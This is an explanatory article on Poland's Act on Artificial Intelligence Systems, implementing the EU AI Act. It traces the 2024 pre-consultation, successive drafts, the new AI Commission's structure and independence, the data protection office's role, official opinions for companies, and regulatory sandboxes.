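# Poland's draft Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems: the 2024 pre-consultation and the drafts of 2024–2025

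## What the EU AI Act left to Poland and what the 2024 pre-consultation found

Poland's Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems provides the offices and procedures for enforcing the EU AI Act in Poland. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for uses it classes as high-risk, and places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs began work on the national law in April 2024 by putting four questions to interested organisations, and published a first bill that October. The bill, number UC71 on the government's legislative list, went through several revisions before parliament passed it in the summer of 2026. The main choices were who the regulator should be, how independent it should be of ministers, what guidance it should give companies and what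 powers it should have over them.

### Why a directly applicable regulation needs a national law

The EU AI Act is a regulation, not a directive, so its bans bind companies in Poland without a Polish statute to repeat them. But somebody in Poland has to receive complaints, open cases and issue decisions, and EU legislators left each member state to choose who does this and by what procedure.

The central provision is *Article 70*, published in its current wording by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on the market comply with the EU AI Act and acts when they do not. It must also name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. A market surveillance authority must also serve as the single contact point for the regulation.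 The authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias", and the state must give them enough money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Within those limits, the state may use one authority or several, new or existing.

States must also write their own rules on penalties and other enforcement measures, as Karsz (2024) pointed out in the law-firm commentary *Who Is Going To Be In Charge?* while the ministry was still reviewing the first replies. The regulation sets the ceilings for fines.

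The European Commission keeps part of the supervision. Its AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and an amending law of July 2026 expands its role. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as AI in products under EU safety law. The AI Office also takes over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A chatbot from the company that trained its model therefore falls to the AI Office, while a Polish firm's recruitment tool built on another company's model stays with the Polish authority. If the Polish authority suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

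The ministry interpreted its task narrowly. In a reply to two members of parliament, Dariusz Standerski, the secretary of state responsible for the bill, wrote that the bans and the duty to train staff in AI applied directly and needed no Polish legislation (Standerski 2025). He added that the bill would set up the institutions and procedures, and that a separate law would deal with high-risk systems. Organisations that wanted the bill to go further got little. When one commenter proposed, among other things, a right to an explanation of AI decisions, the ministry answered in a table of replies on gov.pl that requirements beyond those of the regulation would exceed the bill's scope and burden citizens and businesses needlessly.

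### The deadlines

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The bans and the staff-training duty applied from 2 February 2025. The rules on notifying authorities, general-purpose models, national governance and penalties followed on 2 August 2025. Most of the rest, including the bulk of the high-risk rules, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the last provisions a year later.

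The ministry's slides presenting the first bill, gov.pl's *Projekt ustawy o systemach AI trafia do konsultacji społecznych*, gave only the first and last of these dates as key ones. The date that mattered for the bill was 2 August 2025, by which Poland had to publish contact details for its authorities and report to the European Commission on their money and staff. In the first round of comments, collected in *Konsultacje publiczne Tabela uwag projekt ustawy o SSI* (2025), the business organisation ICC Polska remarked that the ministry meant to cover only the provisions applying from that August and leave the others for later legislation.

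The EU has since postponed some of the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety legislation. This gives Poland more time for its second law but not for its first, because the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities is unchanged. The amendment changes only paragraph 8 of Article 70, on guidance for smaller companies.

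Poland missed the deadline by six days less than a year. Dziennik Ustaw, the official journal, published the finished act, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), on 27 July 2026, the day the EU's amendments took effect. Standerski had promised that in the meantime the ministry would coordinate and would represent Poland in dealings with the European Commission, but he mentioned no interim power to inspect or fine anyone. Most member states were also behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. The EU legislators list late national governance among the reasons why compliance had taken companies more effort than expected.

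### Four questions and some fifty replies

On 2 April 2024, before the regulation had even received its final approval in the Council, the ministry opened what it called a pre-consultation. It ran for three weeks, with no draft on the table. The ministry asked:

1. whether Poland should create a new market surveillance authority or use an existing body;
2. whether a new or an existing body should be the notifying authority;
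3. whether one institution should do both jobs;
4. which groups should come first in information and education campaigns.

The 2024 pre-consultation received more than 50 replies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) reported the results in a slide deck, *Przyszłość AI w Polsce* ("The future of AI in Poland").

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A new market surveillance authority | 33 | 12 |
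| A new notifying authority | 25 | 19 |
| One institution for both functions | 23 | 21 |

Respondents who preferred an existing supervisor suggested the competition and consumer office (UOKiK), the data protection office (UODO), the financial supervisor (KNF), the broadcasting council, the electronic communications regulator (UKE) or the ministry itself. For the notifying role, they most often named the Polish Centre for Accreditation. Answers to the fourth question ranged from citizens and officials to artists and the health service. The trade associations suggested starting with the firms that use AI systems, because the large developers would get their guidance from Brussels anyway.

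Four business associations published their replies to the pre-consultation, and only one directly answered the question of who should supervise AI. IAB Polska (2024), the employers' association of the internet advertising industry, wanted a new body. It argued that no Polish office had resources ready for AI and that every existing supervisor had settled habits and its own priorities. It specifically opposed giving the role to the data protection office. A new regulator, it said, could hire from business and universities and take a fresh look at the subject.

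Members of the employers' confederation Lewiatan could not agree on which body should supervise AI. *Stanowisko Konfederacji Lewiatan do prekonsultacji wdrożenia do polskiego porządku prawnego* (2024) sets out three options: the data protection office with an advisory forum of other regulators, a new body, or the electronic communications regulator. The members who favoured a new body feared that any existing office would see AI through its own speciality. They feared that the consumer office would judge companies from an extreme consumer standpoint and that the data protection office would concentrate on personal data. They also said that existing authorities already took too long over their cases.

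These associations clearly favoured a new regulator partly because it would have no record of strictness. IAB Polska asked for supervision without "excessive rigour", and both it and Lewiatan's members complained that Polish legislators tend to go further than EU law requires. Respondents could answer "yes" to the ministry's first question because they wanted expertise or because they wanted a gentler supervisor.

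The objections to a new regulator were cost, delay and overlap with existing authorities. PIIT (2024), the chamber of the information technology and telecommunications industry, accepted that a new body might be the right answer if it had staff, money and precise powers, and if other authorities lost jurisdiction over its cases. Without those conditions, it expected rent and administration to use up part of a small budget before the regulator hired its first specialist, whereas an existing office could spend nearly all the extra money on people. A new office might also need many months or even years to start work.

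The later delay seems to partly support PIIT's view. The data protection office and the communications regulator already had buildings, staff and procedures, but either would still have needed a statute to give it the new powers, and the statute took until 2026.

According to Poland Insight's *The Future of AI in Poland* (2024), an English account of the ministry's results, supporters of a new body thought it would prevent disputes over competence between existing offices, while opponents thought it would add another party to them. Lewiatan gave the example of online profiling, where the communications regulator already deals with the cookies, the data protection office with the legal basis for the processing, and the consumer office with the effects on customers. If a company profiles people with AI, a new regulator becomes the fourth authority with an interest in the same conduct, and the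 company risks being punished twice for one act. The opponents' argument is stronger, at least as long as the older authorities keep their powers. PIIT's condition that the new body's cases be removed from every other authority's jurisdiction would have solved the problem, but the EU AI Act does not displace data protection or consumer law, so it is hard to see how Poland could have met that condition in full.

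Those who wanted an existing office disagreed about which one. Some PIIT members proposed the President of the data protection office, at the head of a council of other regulators, because AI depends on data. Other PIIT members objected that the office had little experience with areas such as self-driving vehicles and critical infrastructure. A third group would have left supervision with the existing authorities and added a coordinating unit with the power to issue at least guidelines. KIGEiT (2024), the electronics and telecommunications chamber, was also split on creating a new body, and the only existing office it would consider was the communications regulator. The Lewiatan members who preferred that regulator argued that it already has to weigh user protection against investment and innovation in its own market. PIIT and Lewiatan both pointed to Austria, which had already set up an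 AI contact point at its broadcasting and telecommunications regulator.

The associations came closer to agreement on joining the two functions. Lewiatan's members, otherwise at odds, unanimously supported it. KIGEiT and IAB Polska also agreed, arguing that few AI specialists want to work for the state, so Poland should gather them in one place, and that companies would get one reading of the law instead of two. Part of PIIT's membership objected that joining the functions would remove a check. A notifying authority approves the organisations that certify AI systems, and if it also handled complaints about certified systems, it might have to find fault with certifiers it had approved itself.

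Lewiatan and KIGEiT also made a legal argument, but it relied on an early draft of the regulation. Both quoted that draft's "Article 59(2)", under which one national authority performs both functions unless a state has organisational or administrative reasons to name more than one. The adopted Article 70 lets states name one authority or several, with no default. IAB Polska, writing in the same week, cited the right article and claimed only that EU law did not rule out a single authority.

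All this affects how far the ministry's three counts can be relied on. The lead for a new supervisor is solid among those who answered, at 33 to 12, and the supporters would still have come out ahead even if all the others had been against. The result on joining the functions is much less secure. If one organisation had switched sides, the count would have been tied at 22, and two of the probable supporters had relied on a provision that no longer existed.

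It is also unclear how the ministry sorted the replies. The slides had separate bars for firm answers, hedged answers, mixed answers and no answer, but no explanation of how the ministry combined them into two totals. Three national associations, PIIT, Lewiatan and KIGEiT, reported that their members were divided on the first question. The ministry may have counted their replies as mixed, which would leave all three out of the headline figure, or as a yes or a no, which would assign them a position their members had not agreed on.

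The replies were also not independent of one another. The passage on rent and office costs appears almost word for word in the PIIT, Lewiatan and KIGEiT documents, and the passage on the existing offices' lack of expertise recurs in those of Lewiatan, KIGEiT and IAB Polska. Presumably the associations share members, or the members circulated a text. A firm that belongs to three associations could therefore have had its view submitted three times. Companies and citizens who never heard of the pre-consultation did not take part. The exercise gave the ministry a good list of arguments and an early sign that a new regulator would meet little organised resistance from this audience. It did not measure opinion among Polish businesses, let alone the public, and the ministry did not treat it as binding. The bill created a new supervisor, the AI Commission, in line with the first count, but it gave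 the notifying role to the digital affairs minister, against the small majorities in the other two.

### The versions of the bill

The first version, dated 15 October 2024, drew more than 2,000 comments from 110 organisations and individuals, according to Standerski. He said the main changes in the February 2025 version were simpler supervision and enforcement and changes to the regulator's powers and membership. No comparable total exists for the second round. In a letter of 24 June 2025 to 23 institutions and associations, Standerski (2025) wrote only that the ministry had accepted or "explained" most of the comments. The ministry also used "explained" for refusals, as in its answer to the proposal for a right to an explanation.

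A version of 23 June 2025 went to a government committee and not to public consultation, so it is easy to overlook. The children's ombudsman, Horna-Cieślak (2025), cited it by date when she repeated comments that the ministry had not taken up. In his reply of 28 September 2025, Standerski still planned to have the bill in parliament by the end of that month, but the cabinet approved it six months later.

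| Date | Stage | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | First version | Consultation opens 16 October; comments due 15 November |
| 10 February 2025 | Revised version | Second round of consultation |
| 23 June 2025 | Revised version | Goes to the Committee for European Affairs on 26 June |
| 2 September 2025 | Revised version | Goes to the Standing Committee of the Council of Ministers |
| 18 November 2025 | Revised version | Last dated draft before cabinet approval |
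| 31 March 2026 | Cabinet approval | Bill goes on to the Sejm, the lower house, as print no. 2443 |
| 11 June 2026 | Sejm vote | Text goes to the Senate |
| July 2026 | Final act, dated 3 July | President signs; publication on 27 July as item 1003 |

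## The new AI regulator: who appoints it, who sits on it and what other authorities keep

The ministry followed the majority in the pre-consultation and proposed a new supervisor. The first version of the bill, dated 15 October 2024, made the AI Commission a collegial body, whose members would vote on decisions instead of a single president signing them. It would have a chair, two deputies and nine other members, whom Linklaters' *Tech in the know* described as representatives of other institutions. According to Mondaq's *Times change but you are always on committees*, the Prime Minister would choose the chair and the deputies. The commentary argued that the data protection office should supervise AI instead, and questioned whether a body appointed in this way would be independent.

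### The financial regulator as a model

The drafters modelled the AI Commission's structure on the Financial Supervision Authority (KNF), Poland's financial market regulator. Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza (2024), the Polish Chamber of Commerce (KIG), rejected the whole approach in *Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*. KNF was formed in 2006 by merging three specialised supervisors, and it took over a market that already had precise, formal rules. An AI regulator would have no such predecessors and no mature market to supervise, so KIG expected companies to see it mainly as an obstacle. KIG wanted the Commission to start by bringing business, science and government together and training specialists, and to begin supervision only later.

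KIG was right about the history, although the seats for existing regulators would have brought in some of the missing experience. Its timetable was unrealistic, because the state had to name its authorities by August 2025, less than nine months after KIG wrote. The long transition in the EU AI Act, which KIG cited as a reason not to hurry, was mostly for companies. The ministry kept the collegial model, and the bill also gave the AI Commission some of the work KIG had in mind. The February 2025 draft lists support for innovation and educational programmes among the Commission's tasks, alongside inspections and decisions.

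KIG also found a gap in the appointment procedure. A selection panel would nominate up to three candidates, and the Prime Minister would appoint one of them as chair. If the panel nominated only one, the draft left open whether the Prime Minister had to accept that person. KIG proposed requiring at least two candidates, with written reasons for each, and a panel with at least one person each from science, business and civil society.

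### Parliament takes over the appointment

The revised version of 10 February 2025, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), removed the Prime Minister from the appointment procedure. The Sejm would appoint the AI Commission's chair for five years with the consent of the Senate, the upper house, and a chair could serve at most two terms. The two chambers could dismiss the chair early only for a conviction for an intentional crime, a ban on holding senior public posts, loss of civic rights or citizenship, a long illness, resignation, or a breach of the rules on outside work and conflicts of interest.

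The enacted text, as published in Dziennik Ustaw, keeps this arrangement. Its main addition is a one-month deadline for the Senate to vote on an appointment or dismissal. If the Senate doesn't vote in that time, it is deemed to have consented. Candidates need a degree in any subject, a significant record in AI and at least three years in management in the digital sector. KIG had asked for criteria that would admit people from the humanities, but the AI and management requirements will exclude most of them.

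The chair appoints the two deputies from a shortlist of up to three people. In the February draft, the chair also named everyone on the panel that drew up the shortlist. Under the enacted law, the panel has five members. The chair names two, and the Social Council, the President of the data protection office and the president of the Polish Academy of Sciences name one each. This is fairly close to the mixed panel KIG had wanted for selecting the chair. A minority motion by three members of parliament, attached to a committee report of the Sejm (2026), would have let the human rights commissioner name a panel member too, but the enacted law does not include this.

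Election by parliament helps protect a sitting chair, but a dispute between the two chambers over the first appointment could leave the AI Commission unable to take any decisions. The law took effect on 11 August 2026 and gave parliament two months to appoint the first chair. Only the chair can appoint deputies, so until then the Commission has just the four members from other authorities, one short of its quorum of five. An acting chair cannot fill the gap, because only a deputy can serve as one.

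### From nine outside members to four

The number of institutions with a vote fell from draft to draft.

| Version | People on the body | Institutions with a voting representative |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | 12 | Nine, including the data protection office |
| 10 February 2025 | 10 | Consumer office, financial supervisor, broadcasting council, communications regulator, children's ombudsman, labour inspectorate, medicines office |
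| 2 September 2025 | 7 | Consumer office, financial supervisor, broadcasting council, communications regulator |
| Enacted law | 7 | The same four |

The version of 2 September, again called *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), removed the voting rights of the three bodies that represent children, workers and patients. The four bodies that kept their votes mainly regulate markets, although the consumer office and the broadcasting council also protect the public. The draft still let representatives of any minister and the bodies that protect fundamental rights attend meetings without a vote. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Poland* still lists the AI Commission as supervisor in the draft of 18 November 2025. The four institutions were unchanged when the bill reached the cabinet in March 2026, according to TVP Info's *Rząd zajmie się we wtorek projektem ustawy o systemach sztucznej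 inteligencji*.

A smaller body may well decide faster, but the cuts also moved power to the chair. The voting rule hardly changed. Decisions need a simple majority in an open vote, and the chair's vote settles a tie. The quorum was six of ten in the February draft and is five of seven in the later versions.

The chair and the two deputies may well vote together when the chair has picked both deputies. If they do, the February rule would let them defeat a united opposition only at the bare quorum of six, by winning a 3–3 tie. With seven or more people present, the outside members could outvote them. Under the enacted rule, the three win 3–2 with five people present and win the tie with six. They lose only if all four outside members attend and vote against them. Absences are plausible because the outside members have full-time jobs elsewhere and receive only travel and hotel costs. KIG had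 already called it a false economy to expect serious work from unpaid members.

### What the digital minister controls

The February 2025 draft met the EU AI Act's requirement for independence in how the chair would be appointed, but undermined it in almost every other respect. The minister for digital affairs would supervise the AI Commission's office, a separate legal entity in Warsaw that would employ the staff. The enacted law has no such office, and a unit of the ministry does its work.

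| Matter | Draft of 10 February 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Separate office under the minister's supervision | Unit inside the ministry |
| Internal structure | Minister grants the office its statute | No separate statute |
| Budget | Minister approves the yearly plan and any change to it | Money comes from the ministry's part of the state budget, under a cap in the law |
| Pay of the chair and deputies | Minister decides how to set it | Eight and seven times the civil service base amount |
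| Asset declarations | All go to the minister | The chair's goes to the Prime Minister, the deputies' to the chair |
| Acting chair after a death or dismissal | Minister picks one of the deputies | Minister picks one of the deputies |

The February draft gives the minister only a narrow power to choose an acting chair. A chair whose term has expired stays in office until parliament elects a successor, so the minister chooses only when a chair dies or is dismissed, and then only between two people whom the previous chair appointed. The main risk is that the draft sets no limit on how long an acting chair can serve if parliament cannot agree on a new one.

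The February powers over money and organisation were more serious. A minister who approves the yearly plan can slow down an inconvenient regulator without changing any of its decisions, and a chair whose pay depends on the minister has a reason to avoid conflict. The enacted law removes the second problem by fixing the chair's pay. It also adds a clause making the chair, deputies and members independent in their functions.

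The staff, though, have become more dependent on the ministry. The AI Commission can decide cases freely, but the people who prepare them and carry out inspections are now ministry employees. The law describes these employees as independent when they work on the AI Commission's authority, does not let them decide on breaches, and requires the ministry's director general to cooperate with the chair in some decisions about the unit. Even so, if a complaint concerned an AI system that the ministry itself uses, the inspectors would be investigating their own workplace. The minister formally gave up the right to supervise the regulator's office but now controls its building, payroll and budget line. If the AI Commission lacks the money or staff that Article 70 requires, the minister has to make up the shortfall, and the chair has no independent source of funds.

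The change probably saved money. The first version of the bill was expected to cost about 31 million zloty a year. The enacted law caps the state's spending on the whole act at 9.30 million zloty in 2026 and 23.74 million in 2027, rising gradually to 29.68 million in 2035. Even the 2035 cap is below the original plan, before allowing for inflation. The minister monitors spending, and the chair has to make cuts if it threatens to exceed the cap. Sharing the ministry's offices also addresses PIIT's valid concern about rent and administration, but the arrangement makes the regulator less independent.

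### The Social Council

The ministry's slides for the first consultation, *Wdrożenie AI Act*, presented an advisory council of non-governmental organisations, trade unions and businesses as one of the bill's main features. The Social Council has nine to fifteen unpaid members with two-year terms. Ombudsmen, chambers of commerce, unions, universities and foundations, among others, can propose candidates. The enacted law also lets employers' associations and organisations that manage artists' copyright propose them, but limits trade unions to the large ones that the state recognises as representative.

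The Social Council gives the AI Commission opinions on request or on its own initiative. Its opinions appear on the Commission's website but do not bind the Commission. The Council can also pass on requests to open proceedings against a company. The February draft also let it demand an inspection, but the enacted law does not.

The Social Council's strongest power is over the chair of the AI Commission. If the chair breaks the rules on outside work or conflicts of interest, the request for dismissal goes to the Sejm through a resolution of the Council. But the Commission selects the Council's members, chooses its head from two candidates and adopts its rules of procedure. The Commission can also remove a Council member for a conflict of interest or a breach of secrecy. The chair therefore helps choose the people who decide whether to request the chair's dismissal. Council members are somewhat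 more secure under the final text than under the February draft, because the organisation that proposed a member can no longer end the membership by withdrawing its support.

### The minister as notifying authority

The pre-consultation produced no agreement on the notifying authority, and the bill gave this role to the minister for digital affairs. *Unfinished Architecture*, a commentary on the June 2025 version, also describes the minister in this role, supported by the Polish Centre for Accreditation. Under the enacted law, the Centre and the minister draw up the detailed accreditation programme together. The Centre must notify the minister within fourteen days of granting, suspending or withdrawing an accreditation.

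The medicines office, which had lost its vote on the AI Commission, handles the part of notification covering medical devices and laboratory tests that are AI systems or contain AI as a safety component. Neither the February nor the September draft included the amendment to the office's statute that makes this possible, so it must have been added later.

The bill formally separates notification from supervision, as some members of PIIT had wanted. The minister approves the certifiers, and the AI Commission supervises the market. However, the AI Commission's staff are now inside the ministry, so the same institution employs the people who do both jobs. The separation was more convincing in February, when the AI Commission still had its own office.

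### The data protection office's claim

The data protection office needed a clear role in supervising AI, but not necessarily the leading one. Mondaq's commentary concluded that the office should handle all AI supervision because much of the data AI systems process is personal. That goes too far, because a case under the EU AI Act can depend on the safety of a machine that never handles personal data.

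Mirosław Wróblewski, President of the Polish data protection authority (UODO), sent his objections to the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, and UODO published a summary in January 2025, *Comments of the President of the Polish SA on the draft Act* (2025). He wanted significant changes to the supervisory model to fit the EU's general data protection regulation (GDPR). He claimed exclusive competence over personal data in AI systems, and he asked the ministry to clarify the position of his representative on the AI Commission so that UODO could act independently. Data protection authorities may not take instructions from anyone, but the Commission is a collegial body, so its other members could outvote his representative on a question of data protection.

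He also objected that the office was missing from Poland's list of public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Each state names these bodies under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, and they can demand the documentation of high-risk AI systems. The ministry named three on 31 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Ministry of Digital Affairs order on designation of authorities*. The office enforces a fundamental right every day, so its omission is hard to understand.

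The February draft abolished the data protection office's seat on the AI Commission, so its representative could no longer be outvoted, but the office lost its direct influence on decisions. The draft instead required the Commission to cooperate with the office in certain matters and to send it the yearly report. It also let the Commission's chair draw up and update the Article 77 list. The enacted law keeps this rule, so the chair can add the office to the list without a change in the law, and the office could then attend meetings but not vote. Under the enacted law, the yearly report goes only to the Sejm.

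By April 2026, when the bill was in parliament, the Personal Data Protection Office (UODO) had got part of what it wanted. Poland Insight's *UODO Calls for Clearer Role in Poland’s AI Oversight Framework* reported that the office, in a letter to the Chancellery of the Sejm, welcomed the recognition of its exclusive competence but asked for more precise rules on how it and the AI Commission should work together.

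Parliament did little about this. The enacted law lets the office give opinions on personal data in regulatory sandboxes while keeping all its own powers, and gives it the seat on the panel for choosing deputies. But the amendment to the data protection statute is a single sentence providing that the office's President cooperates with the AI Commission. The matching amendment for the financial supervisor also provides for the exchange of information and documents, including confidential ones. If a recruitment tool breaks both the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the law doesn't determine which authority goes first or whether one has to wait for the other's findings. In 2024, companies had feared this kind of overlap.

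For high-risk AI systems used in policing, border control and the courts, Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the supervisor to be either a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. Under the EU directive on police data, those conditions include that the authority chooses its own staff and that they answer only to it. It is unclear whether the AI Commission qualifies, because the enacted law names it as supervisor of AI systems in general but gives it no staff of its own. The February and September drafts listed Article 74(8) among the matters on which the AI Commission had to cooperate with the data protection office, but the enacted law does not. The promised second law, on high-risk systems, could assign these cases to the data protection office or give the AI Commission its own employees.

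## Official opinions and test environments for companies

The bill lets companies ask the AI Commission how the law applies to a product, and it lets some of them test the product under supervision before they sell it. The Polish Chamber of Commerce had wanted the Commission to help companies first and supervise them later, but the bill does not delay supervision.

### From interpretations to opinions

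Under the draft of 15 October 2024, the chair of the AI Commission could issue general interpretations of the rules and, for 150 zloty, an individual interpretation for one applicant. The February 2025 draft, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, gave both tasks to the Commission as a whole. It renamed general interpretations "explanations", which the Commission could issue on request or on its own initiative, and individual interpretations "individual opinions", which still cost 150 zloty.

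An opinion that the consumer office and the financial supervisor have voted on is probably worth more to a company than one official's view. It may take longer to produce, although the AI Commission can vote by correspondence.

The ministry admitted that this service went beyond the EU AI Act. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2025), the impact assessment for the September draft, explained that the rules were very complicated and that companies might struggle to interpret them. The EU AI Act already lets national authorities advise companies, especially small ones. The Polish bill adds a formal procedure, with deadlines and legal effects, for applicants of any size. The ministry had refused to add a right to an explanation of AI decisions, saying the bill should not go beyond the regulation, so it applied that principle selectively. The ministry could argue that an opinion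 creates work for the regulator rather than for companies, as a new right would have done.

### The February procedure, step by step

Suppose a firm in Poznań sells software that copies data from CVs into a standard form and flags missing certificates. The EU AI Act generally treats recruitment tools as high-risk but exempts those that perform only a narrow procedural task and do not profile people. The firm thinks the exemption applies but is not sure.

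Under the October rules, it would have paid 150 zloty and asked the chair for an individual interpretation. Under the February draft, it would go through these steps:

1. The firm pays the fee and describes the software in full. It can ask before the software exists, because the question may concern future events.
2. It sets out its own legal view, here that the exemption applies. It also declares that no other authority or court is already dealing with the matter. If the declaration is false, the opinion has no legal effect.
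3. If anything is missing, the AI Commission gives the firm seven days to supply it. Otherwise the AI Commission drops the application and returns the fee.
4. The AI Commission has 30 days from payment to answer, or 60 days in a particularly complicated case.
5. The opinion assesses the firm's view and gives legal reasons. If the AI Commission misses the deadline, its silence confirms the firm's view, and the firm gets its money back.
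6. The AI Commission publishes the opinion without the firm's name or business secrets.

The firm can ignore the opinion, and the AI Commission can change its position, but the Commission cannot impose an administrative sanction on the firm for doing what the opinion allowed.

The second step probably costs the firm far more than the fee. If the authority does not reply, the firm's own view can become the official answer, so the firm has a good reason to pay a lawyer to write it.

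The draft protected firms that followed an "individual opinion". If a firm received no reply within 30 days, its own view was treated as confirmed, but the draft did not call this confirmation an opinion. The Poznań firm therefore could not have been certain that silence protected it from a penalty. The clause on silence also cited the wrong paragraph for the deadline.

### What the later texts changed

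The version of 2 September 2025, also called *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, closed this gap. If the AI Commission missed the deadline, it would be treated as having issued an opinion that agrees with the applicant. The September draft also made opinions binding on the Commission and on any other state body it consulted on the case.

In return, the AI Commission gained the power to change or revoke an opinion that turns out to be wrong, for example after a court ruling or new guidelines from the European Commission. If the AI Commission agrees with the Poznań firm but a court later reads the exemption more narrowly, the AI Commission can revoke the opinion. The firm must then comply from that point on, but its earlier reliance on the opinion cannot be held against it. The firm cannot file a complaint against the revocation.

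These rules remain in the enacted law, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, along with two weaknesses. The AI Commission may not change an opinion that has had, or could have, irreversible effects, but the ban mentions only changes, so the Commission could apparently revoke the opinion instead. Also, an authority that agrees to be consulted is bound by the result even if the Commission rejects its advice, which gives authorities a reason to decline to be consulted.

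The enacted law also limits each application to one issue and makes the applicant wait 30 days before filing another. If the Poznań firm has three questions, it will need about 90 days to get all the answers, even if none of them is complicated. Under the February draft, it could have put several sets of facts into one application, paid a separate fee for each, and received all the answers within 30 days. The enacted law also removes the refund for firms that fail to complete their applications in time.

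These limits are inconvenient, but some restriction was sensible. When silence counts as agreement, a company can send a small regulator so many questions that it has no time to read them all, and the unread ones receive favourable answers by default. The AI Commission can revoke these answers later, but only if it notices them.

### Where an opinion does not help

The February text protected a company only from the AI Commission's own sanctions. Under the much broader wording of the final text, following an opinion "cannot harm" the applicant, but the opinion still binds only the AI Commission and the bodies it consulted, and only on the facts in the application. If an update makes the Poznań software rank candidates, the firm needs a new opinion.

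The opinion also protects only the company that applied for it. An employer that buys the software can read the published opinion but cannot rely on it in the same way, although a rejected candidate who complains of discrimination is more likely to target the employer. The opinion would not bind a court hearing that claim, though the court might accept it as a sign that the seller had been careful. The enacted law also lets the AI Commission give courts its view in AI cases when the public interest requires it. Neither the opinion nor the Commission's view gives immunity from a claim for damages. The data protection office can also still examine how the software handles job candidates' data, since an individual opinion covers only the EU AI Act and the Polish act.

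An official opinion protects a company least outside Poland, because a Polish statute cannot bind foreign regulators. A German authority, for example, may decide that the software is high-risk and demand changes. If the company refuses, the authority can restrict the software in Germany. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, the restriction counts as justified if neither the European Commission nor another national authority objects within three months, and the other national authorities must then take suitable measures too. The AI Commission might therefore have to act against a product it had approved. For a company that sells only in Poland, 150 zloty is a good price for learning the regulator's view. For an exporter, the opinion is a useful legal argument but not a sound basis for planning European sales.

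### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company develops or tests an AI system before putting it on the market. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, but the ministry was slow to decide how much of this to include in the bill. *Uzasadnienie* (2025), the explanatory memorandum for the February version, lists sandboxes among the subjects for later legislation because the European Commission had not yet issued the detailed rules and planned to do so in 2025 and 2026. But the memorandum also describes a chapter on sandboxes in the bill. The passage about later legislation was probably left over from the October version, when the ministry apparently meant to postpone the subject.

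The February chapter was very detailed, the September one much shorter, and the enacted one long again.

| Matter | February 2025 | September 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets up a sandbox | The chair, if the chair wishes | The chair, as a duty | The AI Commission, as a duty |
| Duration | Up to one year, with one extension of up to six months | Not fixed | Six to twelve months |
| Named duties it can relax | Three | The same three | Fourteen |
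| Fee for small and medium-sized firms | None | None | None |
| Highest fee for others | Four times the monthly minimum wage | Four times | Four times; twice for local governments |
| Progress reports | Every six months | Yearly | Yearly |

The fee is unlikely to keep companies out, since even a large one would pay at most about 19,000 zloty at the 2026 minimum wage. The entry conditions mattered more. Under the February draft, a project had to serve the aims of the EU AI Act and of Poland's digital strategy, and the applicant had to name existing legal barriers that made the project impossible outside a sandbox. The Poznań firm did not know which rules applied to its software, but no rule prevented it from developing it. It could therefore hardly have met the last condition, even though improving legal certainty is one of the purposes of sandboxes under the EU AI Act.

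The September draft dropped the conditions on the digital strategy and on legal barriers, but a project still had to serve the aims of the EU AI Act. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji wrote in the impact assessment that the scope of the sandbox should remain open to innovators. The enacted law relaxes entry further by letting a company join a sandbox just to get help with compliance. Companies still have to win a place in a competition. The AI Commission publishes the criteria, and each applicant submits a plan that covers the test schedule, the handling of personal data, risk management and any tests in real conditions. Applicants without a seat or branch in the EU get only the places left over by other applicants.

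The drafters also dropped a strange rule from the February draft, under which the minister would have set a national limit on the number of people all sandbox projects could affect at once. The limit would have been between 5% and 30% of Poland's registered residents, and a single project could have used a tenth of it. Even the lowest limit would have been almost two million people in a country of about 37 million. The enacted law lets the AI Commission set the numbers according to its capacity and the project. This is better, provided that the Commission sets them much lower.

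#### What the rules allow inside a sandbox

All three versions let the regulator exempt participants from some duties under the EU AI Act. The first two named only quality management, compliance documents and the storage of automatic logs, but allowed exemptions from other duties under EU rules. The enacted list also includes training data, technical documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring after a product goes on sale, but not human oversight, accuracy or cybersecurity.

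Poland's power to grant such releases is doubtful, because a national authority cannot normally waive duties that an EU regulation imposes. Article 57 of the EU AI Act instead protects participants from administrative fines under the regulation if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for damage they cause during the tests. Many of the duties on the Polish list would not yet apply anyway to a product still in development. A company would be safer relying on the EU protection than on a Polish release.

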